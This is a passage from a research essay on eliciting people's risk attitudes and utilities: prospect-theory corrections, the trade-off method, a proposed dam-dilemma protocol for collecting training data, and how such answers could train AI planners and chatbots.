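0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25 × 0.217) ≈ 0.57.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, this kind of correction removed the discrepancy between two ways of measuring utility with gambles. In Doctor and colleagues' data, it also closed the gap between standard gambles and ratings, while correcting for probability weighting alone left a gap of 0.09 standard deviations.

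These are good results for averages, but the correction is large and its parameters come from choices about money. If the patient has no loss aversion (λ = 1), the corrected value is 0.75 instead of 0.57. Attema and colleagues' students were less loss averse about years of life than people usually are about money, so a λ of 2.25 may be too high. Doctor and colleagues also corrected the averages of whole studies, which does not show that the formula works for individuals. Harrison and Swarthout object more fundamentally, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, that the theory needs to explain people's choices much better than it did in their experiments. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker themselves recommend the correction for cases where researchers cannot go through the inconsistencies with each respondent.

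Asking people to compare two gambles, rather than a gamble with a sure outcome, may reduce the need to correct their answers. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), 65 economics students valued two illnesses by five methods. Analyzing their answers with prospect theory instead of expected utility made the values more consistent when students compared a gamble with a sure outcome, but not when they compared two gambles.

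### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) developed a method in which people compare two gambles, so that any distortion of the probabilities cancels out. They asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations.

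| | Years of life with disease 1 | Years of life with disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 | 6 |
| New operation | 2 | ? |

Participants filled in the number of years that would make the operations equally good. The average was 11.3. Wakker and Deneffe then replaced the 6 with each participant's own answer and repeated the question, which gave averages of 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5.

Consider someone who gave exactly these answers, and let *s* be the weight this person puts on disease 2. The first two answers imply

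*s* × [*u*(11.3) − *u*(6)] = (1 − *s*) × [*u*(5) − *u*(2)]

*s* × [*u*(17.0) − *u*(11.3)] = (1 − *s*) × [*u*(5) − *u*(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so going from 6 years to 11.3 must be worth as much as going from 11.3 to 17.0, whatever *s* is. The participants did not know the probabilities, only that about 66% of older people with these symptoms had disease 1 and that the figure was probably lower at their own age. These equally valued steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, so each extra year was worth less than the one before.

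Once researchers know the utilities, they can work out the probability weights. Twenty of the participants also considered a gamble between living for the longest of these periods and living for only 6 years. They said what chance of the longest period would make the gamble as good as living to the first step (11.3 years on average) for sure. The four steps are equal in utility, so the first has a utility of 0.25, and people who maximise expected utility would say 25%. The average answer was 53.5%. A researcher who used only this question, as in the standard gamble, would have put the utility more than twice as high as the trade-off method did. If the trade-off utility is right, the answer implies that people gave a chance of about 53.5% a weight of only 0.25, although loss aversion may account for part of this.

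In a similar experiment with 42 other people, utility for money curved about as much as utility for years of life. Yet people's answers to direct questions about gambles made them look much more cautious with years of life than with money. If this holds more widely, the extra caution comes from how people treat probabilities when life is at stake, so researchers cannot use probability weights from studies of money to analyze choices about years of life.

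The method could be adapted to moral dilemmas by replacing the diseases with bad and good weather, and the years with people rescued. Suppose one plan saves five people in bad weather and six in good weather. Another saves two in bad weather, and respondents say how many it would have to save in good weather to be equally good. The method would also work for Buchak's cautious captain, because Buchak's formula also gives the better outcome a weight that depends only on its probability. It could give wrong results for someone who, like Diamond, cares how chances are shared out, unless every question shares them out in the same way.

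The method's main weakness is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so a respondent who carelessly writes 16 instead of 11 distorts every later step. The questions are also demanding. Wakker and Deneffe excluded nine of the 54 participants because their answers were contradictory or incomplete, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent between the options in the last question.

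Attema and colleagues used unlinked questions in their study of life-years, so errors could not accumulate. They asked seven questions about gaining years and seven about losing them, always with even chances, and estimated a utility curve and the weight people gave to an even chance. A final gamble that could either add or remove years measured loss aversion. This procedure is shorter, but it requires researchers to assume a general shape for the utility curve. Attema and colleagues also let students make a series of simple choices instead of naming a number, because earlier research had found fewer inconsistencies that way.

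### Choices between gambles, self-reports and track records

A designer may want to measure only how cautious someone is, not their whole utility function. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence on three ways to measure caution, aiming to match AI agents to their users.

The best-known test uses a list of choices between two gambles for money. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's version, the safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher sum rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky option in the fifth row, and a more cautious person switches later. A moral version could ask the ship's captain to choose between rescuing 45 people for certain and a chance of saving all 50 that rises with each row.

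Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on lists of choices between gambles when the choices are hypothetical. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people were more cautious when the money was real than when it was hypothetical, and only with real money did they become more cautious as the sums grew. Different tests also often give different results, and even rank the same people differently from most to least cautious. For example, people appear much more cautious when they sell gambles than when they buy them.

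Asking people directly seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The rating was a fairly reliable measure of their general attitude, and self-reports predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Self-reported attitudes to risk in driving, health, money and other areas of life correlated at about 0.5 with each other, and a single factor explained about 60% of the variation.

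Track records are the third source. An investment agent could study a user's past trades, which are the same kind of decision it will make for them. But the record may omit options the user considered and rejected, or the agent may infer a preference when the user did not look at the alternatives. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with the 0–10 question, assigning each user to one of a few broad classes, and then adjusting the agent separately for each type of decision. A travel agent of this kind would send the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before.

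Their case is persuasive for assistants that book flights but weaker for moral choices, because the evidence is mostly about risks people take for themselves. A correlation of 0.5 means attitudes in one area account for only a quarter of the variation in another, and some of that correlation may arise because the same people answered similar questions in one sitting. People may also want to look responsible when they describe how they would treat others, and few have a record of real choices about who faces a risk of death.

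A self-reported score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show what chance of saving all 50 people would justify the captain giving up a certain rescue of 45. Researchers can use self-reports to check answers about gambles, but not as a substitute for those answers. The deaths in a dilemma have to be hypothetical, but researchers could make some stakes real by letting participants gamble with donations to a medical charity.

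### Designing the questions

Probability and the number of people at stake should vary independently. Ryazanov and colleagues changed both together in the missile dilemma, so their results leave open why people dislike an unlikely benefit. Suppose one respondent values *n* lives at √*n* and takes probabilities at face value, while another values every life equally but gives a chance *p* a weight of *p*^1.5. If the number saved is always 1/*p*, both respondents value the gamble at √*p*, and no answer can tell them apart. A choice between saving ten people for sure and a 25% chance of saving 100 can:

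- With square-root values, the gamble is worth 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 and the sure rescue √10 ≈ 3.2, so the respondent takes the sure rescue.
- With weighted probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.25^1.5 × 100 = 12.5 and the sure rescue 10, so the respondent gambles.

The probabilities of harm and benefit also need separate questions, since people can react to them very differently, as they did in the missile dilemma. Each question should state the risk that people already face, because raising a risk from 50% to 75% is different from creating a 25% risk.

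A description should state what happens to everyone under every option. Otherwise readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Respondents may still not believe a complete description, so researchers should ask what probabilities they had in mind and use those in the analysis. Shou and Song found that asking for estimates before the choice made little difference, but it would be sensible to check this by asking some people before and others afterwards.

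Respondents also need to be able to answer that either option is permissible. If they must choose, someone who thinks both are fine will pick one arbitrarily, and researchers will interpret the choice as hesitation between two nearly equal outcomes. But "either is permissible" may not mean that the options are equally good. Researchers can test this by improving one of them slightly, say from 45 sure survivors to 46. If the respondent still thinks both are permissible, the first answer didn't mean that the options were exactly equally good.

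Some respondents should read the odds and others should learn them by sampling outcomes, since the two methods can lead to different choices, as they did for Ann in the hospital survey. When the answers differ, researchers should check which outcomes each person saw before attributing the difference to values. Short records often miss rare harms, so some respondents should see longer records that show those harms at their true rate.

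Some questions should present plans one at a time and others side by side, because Ryazanov and colleagues found that comparing plans directly can change people's judgments. A car's planner always compares several paths, so side-by-side answers are closer to its task. Separate answers may be closer to how the public will judge a single accident. A designer needs both kinds of answer to see whether they conflict.

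Finally, researchers should repeat some questions a few weeks later. Suppose someone would choose a particular gamble nine times out of ten. Two answers to the same question will then differ

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the time, and nobody can predict a single answer with more than 90% accuracy. Without a retest, researchers might blame their model for errors that no model could avoid. A third session would help to separate noise from a change of mind, since someone who has changed their mind should keep giving the new answer.

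### A protocol for collecting training data

These methods could be combined as follows. The protocol is a proposal, and its numbers are only illustrative.

A dam is about to overflow, and its operator can open a gate. If the gate stays shut, all *n* people in a village will die and all *m* people at a campsite will live. If the operator opens it, everyone in the village survives with probability *p*, and otherwise they all die. Separately, everyone at the campsite dies with probability *q*, and otherwise they all live. Respondents say whether the operator should open the gate, should keep it shut, or may do either.

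| What each person answers | Questions | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas with certain outcomes (*p* = *q* = 100%) | 16 | how the person trades killing against saving |
| Only the benefit is uncertain | 8 | the weight of uncertain benefits |
| Only the harm is uncertain | 8 | the weight of uncertain harms |
| Both are uncertain | 8 | whether the two weights work together as expected |
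| A trade-off sequence about numbers rescued | 4 | utility, unaffected by weighting |
| Earlier questions again, two weeks later | 10 | noise |

The numbers of people vary independently of the probabilities. After some questions, respondents report what they thought the chances were. Half of the respondents watch simulated gate openings instead of reading percentages, and everyone sees a few pairs of dilemmas both separately and side by side.

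The model then compares the weighted benefit of opening the gate with its weighted harm:

*R* = (*w*ₛ(*p*) × *n*^*a*) / (*k* × *w*ₕ(*q*) × *m*).

The probability that the person favours opening the gate is

*R*^*c* / (1 + *R*^*c*),

which is 50% when benefit and harm are equal. Answers of "either" should be most common around that point, and the model can include a further parameter for how wide the range is. The other parameters have separate jobs:

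- *a* describes how value grows with the number of people saved. It is 1 if every life adds the same value and ½ for the square-root function.
- *k* is how many times as bad it is to kill someone as to let someone die.
- *w*ₛ and *w*ₕ are the weights of uncertain benefits and uncertain harms.
- *c* is consistency. At 0 the person answers at random, and higher values mean fewer surprises.

Answers about certain outcomes provide no information about the weights and only partly determine utility. Squaring both the benefit and the harm and halving *c* would leave every predicted answer under certainty unchanged but alter the predictions for gambles. The formula's assumption that harm is proportional to the number killed removes this ambiguity, and the trade-off sequence can test that assumption because it measures *a* independently.

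Forty answers are not many for so many parameters, so researchers would probably have to estimate everyone's parameters together, using the group's pattern to help where an individual's answers are not enough. They should not assume that everyone shares the average weights, though, since Manghi and Di Cagno found very large differences between individuals.

### The transfer test

To test transfer, researchers would set aside some of the gambles and compare how well three methods predict the answers to them. The baseline predicts that every respondent will open the gate whenever that saves more lives on average. The transfer method estimates *a*, *k* and *c* from the respondent's certain-outcome answers alone, then uses the true probabilities. The full method also estimates the weights, using the remaining gambles.

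Imagine a respondent, Eva, whose answers under certainty show that she would kill one person to save more than four (*a* = 1 and *k* = 4). Her other answers show that she weights a harm by its probability but weights a benefit that has probability *p* by *p*^1.5.

| Gamble set aside | Baseline | Transfer method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 3 for sure, 50% chance of killing 2 | 3 against 1: open | 3 against 4: keep shut | 3 against 4: keep shut |
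| 10% chance of saving 100, kill 1 for sure | 10 against 1: open | 10 against 4: open | 3.2 against 4: keep shut |
| 50% chance of saving 20, kill 1 for sure | 10 against 1: open | 10 against 4: open | 7.1 against 4: open |

If Eva keeps the gate shut in the first two cases and opens it in the third, the baseline predicts one answer correctly, the transfer method two and the full method all three. If the transfer method beats the baseline across many people, then answers about certain outcomes help predict choices under risk. If the full method does much better still, those answers are not enough on their own. The retest shows how much room for improvement remains.

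All three methods can score well on gambles where they agree, so the test should include many close cases to distinguish between them. Researchers should score the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted choices, since a method that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer has done worse than one that assigns it 55%. A harder test would use probabilities that appeared in none of the fitted questions, or a new story about a hospital. Attitudes to risk vary between areas of life, so success with the dam would not guarantee success with the hospital.

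### Using the answers to train a model

Separate parameters let developers choose which parts of people's answers to copy. A car's planner could use the fitted values with the true probabilities, or include people's weights if the developers decide it should be as cautious as people are. In either case, it would not need to copy the noise in their answers. In ordinary preference training, the share of people who agree can determine whether a system gambles. Developers using separate parameters would still have to decide how to combine the answers of people who disagree, but they could see whether the disagreement is about values, probabilities or neither.

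A chatbot does not calculate expected utilities from a fitted formula, so developers could include the gambles themselves in its training examples. They should then test it on new gambles in different stories, with both small and large stakes, because the size of the stakes affected even GPT-5.6 Sol's caution in Mikaelson and colleagues' 2026 tests.

Existing projects could add a few such questions. For example, the CoVal ratings of criteria for a good answer may depend on what else people had in mind. Doctor and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers. Similarly, a criterion rated 8 might be rated 5 in a list of more serious criteria.

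A gamble would test whether the ratings work as utilities. Someone who gave one criterion an 8 and another a 4 could choose between a chatbot that always meets the second and one that meets the first in half of its answers and otherwise meets neither. If the ratings are utilities and failing both criteria counts as zero, the two chatbots are equally good:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

If most people who gave these ratings preferred the reliable chatbot, and still preferred it a few weeks later, developers should not average the ratings as if they were utilities.
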